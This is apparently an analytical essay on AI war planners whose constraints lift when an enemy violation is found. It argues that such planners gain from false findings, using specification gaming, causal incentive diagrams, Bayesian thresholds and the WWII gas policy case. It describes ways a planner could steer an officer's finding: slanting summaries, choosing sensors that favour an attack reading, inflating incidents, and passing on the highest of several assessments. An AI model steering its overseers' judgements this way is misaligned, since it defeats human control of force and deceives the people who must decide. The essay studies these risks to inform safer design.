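# When AI War Planners Gain from Finding Enemy Violations

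## Restraint that depends on the enemy's conduct, and the planners that work under it

Some limits on what a military may do hold only while the enemy keeps to them too. A government may forbid its forces to use a certain weapon, or to attack a certain class of target, until the enemy does so first. Many of the states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans poison gas in war, reserved the right to stop observing the ban towards an enemy whose forces broke it. A limit that holds unless a stated event has occurred is a conditional constraint, and the event here is an enemy violation.

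An AI planner proposes or chooses military courses of action by how well they score on an objective, such as ground held or enemy units put out of action. It can usually find a higher-scoring plan when it is allowed to use more means. If a restraint binds only while the enemy also observes it, the planner's score therefore tends to rise once somebody concludes that the enemy has broken it. In war, that conclusion often rests on poor evidence.

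In a fictional war between Blue and Red, Blue's planner may not interfere with Red's military satellites unless Red has deliberately interfered with Blue's. A Blue communications satellite goes silent and stops responding to commands. Debris may have hit it, a solar storm may have upset its electronics, a part may have failed, or Red may have attacked it, perhaps by jamming its radio link or breaking into its control software. In the first hours, Blue's main evidence is the silence, which fits all four explanations. It is also possible that a Red jammer aimed at drones spilled over into the satellite's frequencies. Red would then have caused the outage unintentionally, and Blue's planner would still not be allowed to interfere with Red's satellites.

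Before Blue can lift the limit, it therefore has to establish that something was done to the satellite, that it was deliberate, and that Red did it. This judgement is called attribution, and a formal conclusion that Red committed the violation is called a finding. Blue can make a false finding, when Red committed no violation, or miss a violation that Red did commit.

### Limits a state chooses and limits the law sets

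The law of war does not require Blue's rule. A state at war may generally attack an enemy's military satellites, subject to its usual duties towards civilians. Blue has chosen not to, presumably because it would rather have both sides' satellites working than neither's. Because Blue set the limit itself, it can also change it. It can require strong or weak proof of a violation, and it can lift the limit for an hour or for the rest of the war.

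A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war that the law permits, under strict conditions, to make an enemy stop its own violations. If Red used a forbidden weapon against Blue's troops and Blue answered with the same weapon, Blue's response would be unlawful unless it qualified as a reprisal. The standard modern statement of the law is Rule 145 in the 2005 study of customary humanitarian law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). As *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* words the rule, belligerent reprisals, where international law does not prohibit them outright, "are subject to stringent conditions in international armed conflicts".

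The ICRC's commentary on the rule lists those conditions. A state may take a reprisal only in response to a serious violation that the enemy has already committed, and only to bring the enemy back to the law. It must have no lawful way left to do this. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation. The highest level of government must make the decision, and the reprisal must stop once the enemy complies. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, which cites Rule 145 among its sources, also lists the last two conditions. Some targets are off limits whatever the enemy has done. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European land forces, lists those that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects from reprisals: civilians, cultural objects, the environment, infrastructure that a population needs to survive, and installations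 containing dangerous forces, such as dams.

The condition about government matters most for an AI planner. A planner that lifted a constraint of this kind by itself would put its state in breach even if its finding were correct, because it has no authority to make that choice. The requirement of a prior violation matters almost as much, and a suspected violation does not meet it.

The law of countermeasures, a related field, covers more fully what happens when the injured side gets its facts wrong. Countermeasures are steps short of force that one state takes in response to another's breach of an obligation, such as suspending a treaty duty of its own. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 49, an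 injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to induce it to comply. The injured state may only temporarily suspend its own obligations towards that state, and must do so as far as possible in a way that lets performance resume.

Under the Commission's commentary, a countermeasure need not mirror the offence. The Commission reasons, in the United Nations text, that the injured state may be unable to take the same or a related measure, and that for some obligations, such as human rights, answering in kind would hardly induce anyone to comply. Blue's rule of satellites for satellites is therefore narrower than the law of countermeasures requires. The commentary on Article 49 also applies an objective standard, under which a countermeasure is justified only if the other state in fact committed the wrong. A state that acts on its own assessment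 does so at its own risk, and if the assessment proves mistaken, it may itself be responsible for a wrongful act even if it acted in good faith.

The same logic applies to reprisals, although these articles do not govern acts of war directly because countermeasures may not involve force. Without a prior violation by the enemy, a reprisal has no excuse and is an ordinary breach of the law of war.

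Legal liability for a false finding does not extend to limits that a state has chosen for itself. Suppose Blue jams Red's satellites in response to an apparent attack that later turns out to have been a debris strike. Blue has broken no law, because it was always free to jam them. But a restraint that protected both sides' satellites is gone, and Red, which knows that it did nothing, now has a real violation to point to. Self-imposed limits are also the ones that a government could most easily write into software with a condition attached, because no law reserves the decision to lift them for ministers.

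### From a silent satellite to a new plan

The arrangement has the same parts whatever its legal basis. An event leaves evidence. In the satellite case, the event is whatever happened in orbit, and the evidence is the last telemetry, tracking data, space-weather readings, and perhaps an intercepted Red message. A person or program weighs the evidence and either finds a violation or declines to. A finding triggers release, the lifting of the conditional constraint. The planner then searches again with the previously forbidden options allowed and produces a new plan.

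Each step depends only on the one before it. The planner bases its new plan on the permission that came from the finding, without re-examining the event in orbit. Release may be as mechanical as a database field changing from "no" to "yes". If the finding is wrong, no later step corrects it. A Blue staff could add a check at release, or release only a little at a time, but without these measures the restraint depends entirely on one judgement.

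The benefit comes from the new plan, which scores higher. The release value is how much the planner's best achievable score rises when the constraint is lifted. This gain would not matter if the system kept the score from influencing the evidence or the finding, but in practice that separation may be weak. A planner that processes thousands of reports an hour is an obvious tool for summarising telemetry, ranking the possible causes of an outage, or deciding which sensor should look at the dead satellite next, and each of these jobs affects the finding.

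### Why a false finding counts as specification gaming

AI researchers call what can follow specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective or rule without doing what its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was meant to place a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks was fairly hard, and the agent instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything.

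Blue's rule has the same weak point. As written, it forbids interference with Red's satellites "unless Red has deliberately interfered". A computer can't look up whether Red has done so, only whether a finding is on file, so the working system forbids interference unless there is a finding. A false finding fully satisfies that condition but defeats the rule's purpose, because Red had left Blue's satellites alone and Blue wanted to leave Red's alone for as long as that was true.

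A false finding that Red interfered breaks the written rule, because Red did not interfere, and this gives Blue a good reason to discipline whoever signed it. But the planner is stopped only by the constraint in the software, which treats the finding as proof of interference. The gap between the finding and the fact is a flaw in the specification, the same kind of flaw as measuring a stack of blocks by the height of one face.

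Krakovna and colleagues trace many such flaws to the assumption that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification itself. The assumption holds in a sealed simulator but fails in the world, where any specification has a physical form, such as a function stored on a computer or a preference in a person's head. The status of Blue's constraint likewise exists as a database entry and as the belief of the officer who made the entry, and a planner that writes that officer's briefing can change both.

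Some false findings are honest mistakes, as when a tired analyst takes debris for an attack. In a single case, a mistake may be impossible to tell from gaming, particularly because gaming requires no intent on the planner's part, only a process that favours whatever scores well. The difference should be visible over many cases. Honest errors depend on the quality of the evidence and the standard of proof, and should not vary with what the planner stands to gain. If the score is influencing how the planner reads evidence, similar evidence should lead to findings of a violation more often when release from the restraint is worth more.

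### Military planning systems in late 2026

The public record on real planners is patchy, and nearly all of it concerns the United States. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to put AI agents to work on campaign planning and wargaming, at first for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the network will connect AI agents with military users to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, beginning with decision-making and "predictive targeting", while humans supervise. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*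 (Tucker, 2026) indicates the intended speed.

It is unclear how much of this works. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the department set a July deadline for first demonstrations across its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. It missed the deadline and, as of their August article, had made no statement about the projects' status. Systems for picking targets are further along. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets.

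US targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at, without telling the public. Bloomberg reporters later reviewed the document, and The Straits Times published their account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war may call for completely autonomous systems. The document also includes warnings against over-reliance on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, where a limit like Blue's would normally appear.

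Under the doctrine, AI may also compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". This passage attracted less notice but matters more for the satellite case. A force that followed the doctrine could end up using AI both to check the evidence of what happened and to propose a response, and Bloomberg reported no requirement to keep the two jobs separate.

For now, humans officially make the decisions. In the longer version of a Bloomberg story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Written policy requires less. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over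 the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a human in the loop, because a person can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive is also about weapons, and it is unsettled whether it covers software that selects targets or drafts plans. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening the definition so that software that fuses sensor data and chooses targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

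The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September. As of 2 December 2026, there is no public report that he has done so, though he may have changed the 2023 text without one. The Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but that notice may not become public, and the targeting doctrine went unreported for about two months.

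The visible change is to the organisation chart. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes it as still a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on the follow-up. The command mainly concerns drones and robotic systems, and the proposal does not settle who may lift a constraint.

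Oversight of the systems already in development is thin. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including some for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect that they would learn of a false finding through routine monitoring.

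No fielded planner is publicly known to lift its own constraints. The systems on record recommend and rank options, and people approve them. This is fairly weak evidence about what exists, because rules of engagement and the software that applies them are largely secret. The problem can also arise when a planner needs a person's approval to lift its constraints. In the satellite case, it would arise if the planner wrote an assessment that gave an attack as the leading explanation for the outage, and an officer with a few minutes to decide signed it.

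## Why lifting a constraint is worth something to the planner

Once the officer signs the assessment, Blue's planner may use plans it previously had to reject. Suppose it scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how much ground Blue is likely to hold after a week. The best plan that leaves Red's satellites alone scores 60, and the best plan that jams them scores 75. The release value is the difference, 15 points.

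If Red behaves the same either way, the release value cannot be negative. Call the set of plans that the constraint allows A, and the set that Blue allows after release B. Release adds plans and takes none away, so B contains everything in A, including the 60-point plan. Writing S(p) for the score of a plan p, the release value R is

R = (highest S(p) in B) − (highest S(p) in A) ≥ 0

At worst the new permission is useless, so the planner keeps its old plan and R is zero. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same step in one of its proofs, that an agent's best attainable score cannot fall when the only change is a larger set of policies to choose from.

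In a real search, a planner with ten minutes might spend them all on jamming plans and miss the good ground plan. An engineer can prevent this by having the planner keep the old plan as a fallback. Release value also changes with the state of the war. It may be zero in a quiet week and 30 points on a night when Blue's line is about to break and only jamming would save it.

### When extra options hurt

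The inequality depends on Red behaving the same way whether or not Blue's planner may jam. Extra options can hurt a planner whose opponent reacts to them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gives the example of a man buying a house from a seller who knows it is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that he would refuse and settles for $16,000, so the buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. Schelling (1980) concludes more generally that freedom of choice is not always an advantage when each side's conduct depends on what it expects of the other.

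Blue's rule may work in a similar way. Red's commanders leave Blue's satellites alone partly because they believe Blue will leave theirs alone. If Blue drops the rule, Red may decide to strike first, and Blue's best score might then fall by 10 points to 50.

The loss in this example occurs because Red knows that Blue is now allowed to jam. If Red reacted only to actual jamming, a planner that foresaw the reaction could leave the satellites alone and still get its 60 points. Extra options therefore hurt a competent planner only when the enemy knows about the rule and responds to the options it makes available. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Rules of engagement are largely secret, so many constraints on a planner will do little to influence the enemy in this way.

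Even where the effect is real, the planner may not account for it. A planner that treats Red's behaviour as fixed will calculate a gain of 15 points where Blue stands to lose 10, and will choose its actions based on the calculated gain.

Schelling also points out that a negotiator can commit himself by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see this. A planner under a fixed constraint could be such an agent. But if the planner helps decide whether the constraint still applies, its instructions are easier to change than they look, and Red has less reason to rely on them.

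### From the planner's action to its score

The planner can gain from release only if its actions affect whether release happens. In the satellite case, an action such as how the planner words a telemetry summary affects the evidence the officer sees. That evidence affects the finding, which determines which plans are permitted and therefore the best score.

Suppose a neutral summary leads the officer to find a violation 20 per cent of the time, and one that lists an attack first does so 50 per cent of the time. (How far a summary can move him depends on his decision threshold, the strength of evidence he requires before he signs.) The expected score is 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 63 after the neutral summary and 60 + 0.5 × 15 = 67.5 after the other. The gain of 4.5 points is the release value multiplied by the rise in the probability of a finding, and the calculation does not include whether Red attacked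 anything.

Everitt and colleagues provide a formal way to analyse chains like this one. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, with no loops. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent maximises), and the rest are facts about the world. Their results cover diagrams with one decision. Blue's planner makes at least two, since it writes the summary and later picks a plan, but the diagram can represent the later choice as a fixed rule of picking the best plan that Blue permits.

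An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so improves its score. In the formal definition, the agent has such an incentive on a variable X, in a given situation, if for every optimal policy

E[U, with X as it would have been under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's utility, E is the expected value, and d is an alternative decision. The left-hand side describes a slightly odd hypothetical. The agent does what it would have done anyway, and everything turns out as it would have, except that X takes the value it would have had under d, and whatever depends on X changes accordingly.

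In Blue's case, X is the finding, the optimal decision is the summary that puts an attack first, and d is the neutral summary. If the planner sends the attack-first summary but the officer decides as he would have after reading the neutral one, the expected score drops from 67.5 to 63. The two sides of the formula differ, so the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the finding.

The diagram alone often shows where such incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if the arrows lead from the decision, through X, to a utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to change those opinions.

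In Blue's diagram, the path goes through the finding and not the event in orbit, because no summary can change what has already happened there. The planner therefore has an incentive to influence the conclusion about the event, but not the event itself. The event still affects its score, since a real Red attack would make a finding more likely, and on average the planner scores higher in wars where Red breaks the restraint. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Red's conduct has positive value of control, which means that the planner would benefit from setting that variable if it could. Before the satellite fails, the planner may also have an incentive to influence Red's conduct, because a plan that flies Blue's satellites provocatively close to Red's might cause a real violation.

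"Admits" here means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive; other sets may not. If the officer never reads the planner's summaries, the probability of a finding stays at 20 per cent whatever the planner writes, and the planner has nothing to gain. If jamming is useless, the release value is zero, and a finding is worth nothing however easily the planner can obtain one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of part of this work, separates the graph, which gives only the structure, from the model, which adds the numbers. Only a model can show that an incentive is present, but the graph alone can rule one out, because if the path is missing, no choice of numbers could create the incentive.

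Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, that the analyst has to know the causal relationships in advance, and that the diagrams represent relationships that change over time poorly. The last limitation matters in war, where an officer who checks every summary in the first week may be signing them unread by the fourth. Blue's engineers would have to estimate for themselves how far the planner's actions shift the probability of a finding and how much release from the constraint is worth.

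### Where the pressure enters

The diagram does not show how a planner would come to act on the incentive. This could happen in at least three ways, depending on how its developers built it and how its users chose it.

Developers may train a planner by reinforcement learning, in which it fights many simulated wars and whatever behaviour came before a high score is strengthened. Some of those wars will contain an ambiguous event, such as a satellite going silent. A policy (the planner's learned rule for what to do) that steers half of these events to a finding averages 67.5 points in those wars, and one that steers a fifth of them there averages 63. Training will therefore favour the first policy, even though nobody set out to reward findings. This happens only if the simulation lets the planner influence the finding and does not penalise false ones. Both conditions seem likely in a simulator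 built to teach manoeuvre, where the cause of a satellite failure may be just a line in the scenario file. A planner that learned in training to treat silence as an attack may also keep doing so in a war where lifting the constraint gains it nothing.

A planner with no such habit can arrive at the same behaviour by search. Planning software of this type predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted score. If those actions include choosing a sensor, the search compares sensors by score too. Red jams drones near the front every day, so an aircraft that listens for radio signals will almost certainly pick up a Red jammer, while a tracking radar might find a cloud of debris. The planner sends the aircraft because it predicts that the aircraft's report is more likely to lead to release. The officer then gets an accurate report of strong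 Red signals that doesn't mention debris, because nobody looked for it. This can happen only if the planner's model connects sensor readings to findings and findings to permissions. A planner that searches only over troop movements has no such connection to exploit.

Commanders can also introduce the pressure themselves, by keeping the planners that win exercises. Suppose two planners are equally skilled, but one reads ambiguous events generously and so averages 4.5 points more. If each planner's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the generous planner will win about 62 per cent of single comparisons. Over 20 exercises each, it will have the higher average about 92 per cent of the time. Live exercises are expensive and few, so selection by commanders alone should be slow. A contractor that tests hundreds of versions overnight and ships the winner would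 select generous planners much faster. Neither the commanders nor the contractor needs to look at any findings, and the method would favour generous findings even among planners that run on fixed, hand-written rules.

None of these routes requires an intention to deceive, though the word "intention" needs care. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway, so he intended to collect it. The car was a side effect, because he would have lit the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that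 intention in this sense has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive.

By this test, the searching planner intends the release, because if release were guaranteed whichever sensor it sent, the radar would be just as good as the aircraft. The trained planner might keep putting attacks at the top of its summaries even if release were guaranteed, and in that case it has a habit that training favoured, not an intention. To deceive the officer in the ordinary sense of the word, a planner would have to represent his belief as false. Neither planner has to do that, or represent his beliefs at all, so an investigator who searched either planner's records for a lie might well find none.

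### Would a better objective remove the gain?

The score used so far, ground held after a week, is crude. It leaves out Red's retaliation, the later loss of Blue's own satellites, and the risk of a wider war. An obvious objection is that a good objective would include them. Suppose the expected harm from escalation takes 20 points off the jamming plan. That plan then scores 55, the planner keeps its 60-point plan, and the release value is zero. On this view, release would have value only when jamming was worth doing with all the harms counted, and there seems little reason to worry about a planner that gains from being allowed to do something sensible.

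The arithmetic is correct. But if Blue's staff trusted the score to count escalation properly, they would hardly need the rule, because the planner would leave Red's satellites alone whenever it should. They wrote the rule because they suspected that the score left something out. It probably omits the value of the restraint itself. Schelling argues that the two sides in a limited war may respect its rules because, once either side breaks them, neither can be sure of finding new ones in time to stop the war from widening. The value of that restraint is hard to express in points of ground.

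When release value is positive and Red has done nothing, the planner's score therefore favors what Blue wrote the rule to prevent. After a real violation, the score and the rule don't conflict, because Blue accepted jamming in that case. They conflict only when a finding is false, because the planner's score then rises while Blue gets something it had decided against.

This reply does not cover every constraint. A government may trust its objective completely and still want to bind itself, for the reasons Schelling gives, or may have a legal duty that holds whatever the calculation shows. These cases do not support the objection, however. A promise to the enemy is useful because Blue keeps it even when breaking it would benefit Blue. At such a moment, an objective that counts all of Blue's gains and losses from then on may still give release from the promise a positive value.

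A better score does help, as the objection says. If the objective counts half of the harm from escalation, the jamming plan scores 65, the release value falls to 5, and the gain from the slanted summary shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.5. A designer could also exclude gains that come through the finding by using a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects only along permitted causal routes. But estimates of escalation are rough, and the planner picks whichever plan scores highest, so it will tend to pick plans whose risks the estimate understates. Lifting a constraint gives it more such plans to choose from.

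### Poison gas in the Second World War

American policy on poison gas in the Second World War was a conditional constraint, and a president who wanted to lift it had reports that could have justified doing so. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate had never ratified it, so the government had chosen the restraint itself. Roosevelt warned in his *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". A year later he added that the country would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

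Reports of Japanese gas attacks had been arriving since 1937. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* reproduces a US War Department intelligence file dated 15 November 1941, with the President on its distribution list. The Chinese claimed 876 attacks. The file's compiler wrote that most reports had little or no confirmation, but the evidence in a few cases was conclusive. In the autumn of 1937, a British navy doctor examined supposed mustard-gas casualties from the Shanghai front, ten days after the alleged attack, and said "it might have been scabies". After fighting at Matang in July 1938, another British doctor examined 19 soldiers, and the American embassy accepted his diagnosis without question. In October 1941, the US military attaché called the first reports of gas at Ichang vague and unreliable. An American journalist then returned from the front there with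 details, and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service concluded that the gas was lewisite, a blister agent.

More reports of Japanese gas use followed the 1942 warning, but Roosevelt did not retaliate. The historian Barton Bernstein, in American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, writes that a president looking for a pretext might have seized on them. Roosevelt and his advisers instead accepted that something had happened but attributed it to local Japanese commanders rather than to the policy of the Japanese state.

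Bernstein thinks they were right, but later evidence makes this less certain. Wakabayashi cites an order of 13 May 1939 in which Japan's Imperial Headquarters told field units to use "special material yellow", a code name for mustard gas or lewisite, and to study its value in operations. The order came three years before Roosevelt's warning, so it does not establish what Tokyo wanted in 1942. But according to a wartime intelligence report reproduced by History Commons, local commanders had orders not to start using gas at their own discretion, and needed permission even to use certain smoke bombs, in case British and American forces misunderstood. Whatever the truth, Washington had evidence that could have supported a finding of violation, and it chose the interpretation that kept the restraint in place.

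One possible reason is that lifting the constraint offered little military benefit. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, held that "hit for hit and pound for pound" no chemical weapon was as effective as high explosive. According to Bernstein's *American Heritage* article, the leaders of the Army Air Forces, who were committed to bombing, had come to a similar view. The Army's planners saw more use for gas in the Pacific but feared that Germany might respond by using it against the coming landings in France. In 1944, after Churchill demanded a "cold-blooded calculation" of the benefits of using gas, British advisers told him that it would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would probably bring German retaliation.

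Low release value is only one possible explanation. Roosevelt sincerely loathed gas, and about three-quarters of Americans opposed using it first. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues that American policy mainly reflected the coalition that controlled it, and that conduct at times conflicted with declared policy. Wakabayashi considers the Allies' wartime silence about gas in China still unexplained. Until 1945 these motives all favored the same policy, so the case cannot show which of them determined it. The most insistent early plea for gas came from Major General William Porter, chief of the Chemical Warfare Service, who argued after the heavy casualties at Tarawa in 1943 that it could shorten the war. This is suggestive because his service had the most to gain from release, though it also knew the most about gas.

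By mid-1945, Germany had surrendered, and the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents to Japan's 7,500. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, now wanted to use gas against Japanese troops, and General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to. Pressure for release rose with release value, roughly as the theory would predict, but the Army did not reclassify the earlier reports from China as a violation. Its planners instead proposed changing the policy and educating the public to accept the change. A top-secret Army report had warned that a "framed incident" was unlikely to stay hidden for long. Marshall apparently never took the proposed policy change to President Truman, and the war ended in August.

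*What's Wrong With Gas Warfare?* (Fair, 1966), a US Army War College paper by a Chemical Corps officer who favoured gas weapons, recounts the first chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915. The German advance had been stuck since the previous September, and the High Command hoped that gas would get it moving again. Germany's official reason was retaliation for tear-gas grenades that the French had used in 1914, but by the time of the attack Germany had itself fired about 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians. Germany was also careful about the wording of an 1899 declaration that banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, so it released the chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French and Canadian trenches.

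## How ambiguous evidence becomes a finding of violation

The officer who has to decide whether Red attacked Blue's satellite can't know the answer, but he can work out how likely an attack is. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. He starts with a prior, the probability he would give to an attack before looking at the details of this outage. He then multiplies the odds by how much better the details fit an attack than an innocent cause:

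odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)

Suppose one in ten satellites that go silent was attacked, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 9. The telemetry shows the radio link dropping within a second, with no earlier fault, and Blue's engineers judge this three times as likely if Red attacked as if it did not. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. An innocent cause is still three times as likely as an attack, even though the evidence favours an attack by three to one. An officer who ignored the starting odds would put the probability of an attack at 0.75.

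The prior is the least certain number in the calculation, because few satellites have ever come under attack and nobody has reliable data on past cases. If the officer believed that three in ten silent satellites had been attacked, the same telemetry would raise his estimate of the probability of attack to 0.56.

### Two thresholds for the same evidence

How sure the officer should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the authority he acts for puts the harm of a false finding at 90 and the harm of a missed violation at 10. If the probability of an attack is p, making a finding costs 90(1 − p) on average and declining costs 10p. A finding is the better choice only if

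10p > 90(1 − p), which means p > 0.90

At 0.25, a finding would cost 67.5 on average and declining would cost 2.5, so he should decline and keep looking.

The planner faces different costs. It gains the release value, R, whether the finding is true or false. It loses something only if its designers have added a penalty, L, for false findings and somebody later exposes this one, which happens with probability e. Its expected gain from a finding is R − (1 − p)eL, and this is positive when

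p > 1 − R/(eL)

If the right-hand side is negative, the threshold is zero. Suppose the release value is 15, the chance of exposure is 0.25 and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty for a finding that is certainly false is then 10, less than the 15 the planner gains, so the planner does better by calling every case a violation. Increasing the penalty to 600 raises the expected penalty to 150 and the threshold to 0.90, the same as the authority's.

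| Release value | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 600 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 600 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 600 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 600 | 0 |

The match at 0.90 holds only for one release value and one chance of exposure, and both change during a war. The chance of exposure may be harder to maintain, because nobody can examine a dead satellite in orbit, and the only people who know for certain what happened to it may be on Red's side. Adding a penalty for missed violations, which the formula leaves out, would lower the planner's threshold further.

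The officer signs the finding, not the planner. The planner benefits from a signature whenever the probability of a violation is above the planner's threshold. If that threshold is below 0.90, then for any probability between the two, the planner gains from a signature that the officer ought to refuse. The planner can get that signature in several ways when the probability is really 0.25.

### Looking again and again

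Even an honest process will produce a false finding if it runs often enough. Suppose Blue's procedure wrongly finds a violation in 5 per cent of innocent incidents. Over twenty innocent incidents with independent errors, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If one finding lifts the restraint for the rest of the war, the 5 per cent figure greatly understates the risk of lifting it by mistake. A planner can raise that risk by sending the officer more incidents, such as brief losses of signal that an engineer would once have ignored.

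The officer can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose he receives four reports on one incident, and each seems three times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 81, which raises his probability from 0.10 to 0.90. If all four summarise the same telemetry, they count as one report, and the probability should rise only to 0.25.

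Learning systems have made this mistake in experiments with reward machines. A reward machine is a set of task rules written as a small state diagram. Detected events move the agent from one state to the next and determine its reward. Blue's rule could be written this way, with one state in which the planner may not jam, another in which it may, and a finding that moves it from the first to the second. Most work on reward machines assumes that the agent always knows which events have happened. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*.

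In one test, a robot on a small grid had to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It could not tell whether ore was gold and had only a probability that each square held gold. One existing method treated every dig as independent evidence. Robots using it usually dug in the same square repeatedly, which raised the calculated probability that they were carrying gold, even though a square either holds gold or does not. A version that treated repeated digs in the same square as having the same result handled errors in the probabilities much better.

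Waiting can have the same effect as digging. In another test, a cleaning robot stood outside a kitchen where each chore had a one-in-three chance of needing no work. The same method calculated the probability that a chore was done after t steps as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. This reached 98 per cent after ten steps, although nothing had happened and the correct probability was still one third. A Blue system that counted each hour without a signal from a satellite as new evidence would, in much the same way, calculate a probability of attack close to 100 per cent.

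These were toy problems, and the false beliefs didn't help the robots. The task required real gold, so a robot that delivered worthless ore failed. Blue's planner would benefit from the same kind of error, because a finding of violation gives it permission whether or not a violation occurred.

### Choosing among readings

Analysts who see the same telemetry will disagree, and so will several runs of the same language model. Suppose each assessment is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The correct probability of 0.25 is −1.10 on this scale. The highest of five such assessments is on average 1.16 units higher, at about 0.06, or a probability of about 0.52. All five assessments are honest, and the bias comes entirely from passing on the highest.

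Repeating the assessment would rarely be enough on its own to persuade an officer who signs only at 0.90. An assessment would have to be 3.3 standard deviations too high, and the planner would need roughly 1,400 attempts for an even chance of one, though software could produce that many in an afternoon. It is much easier to persuade an officer who signs at 0.50 because he is tired or his superiors want speed. A single assessment reaches that threshold 14 per cent of the time, and the highest of five does so about half the time.

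The officer could correct for the selection if he knew he was reading the highest of five assessments. He usually won't know, because the assessment he receives looks the same as it would if it were the only one.

### Choosing where to look and when to stop

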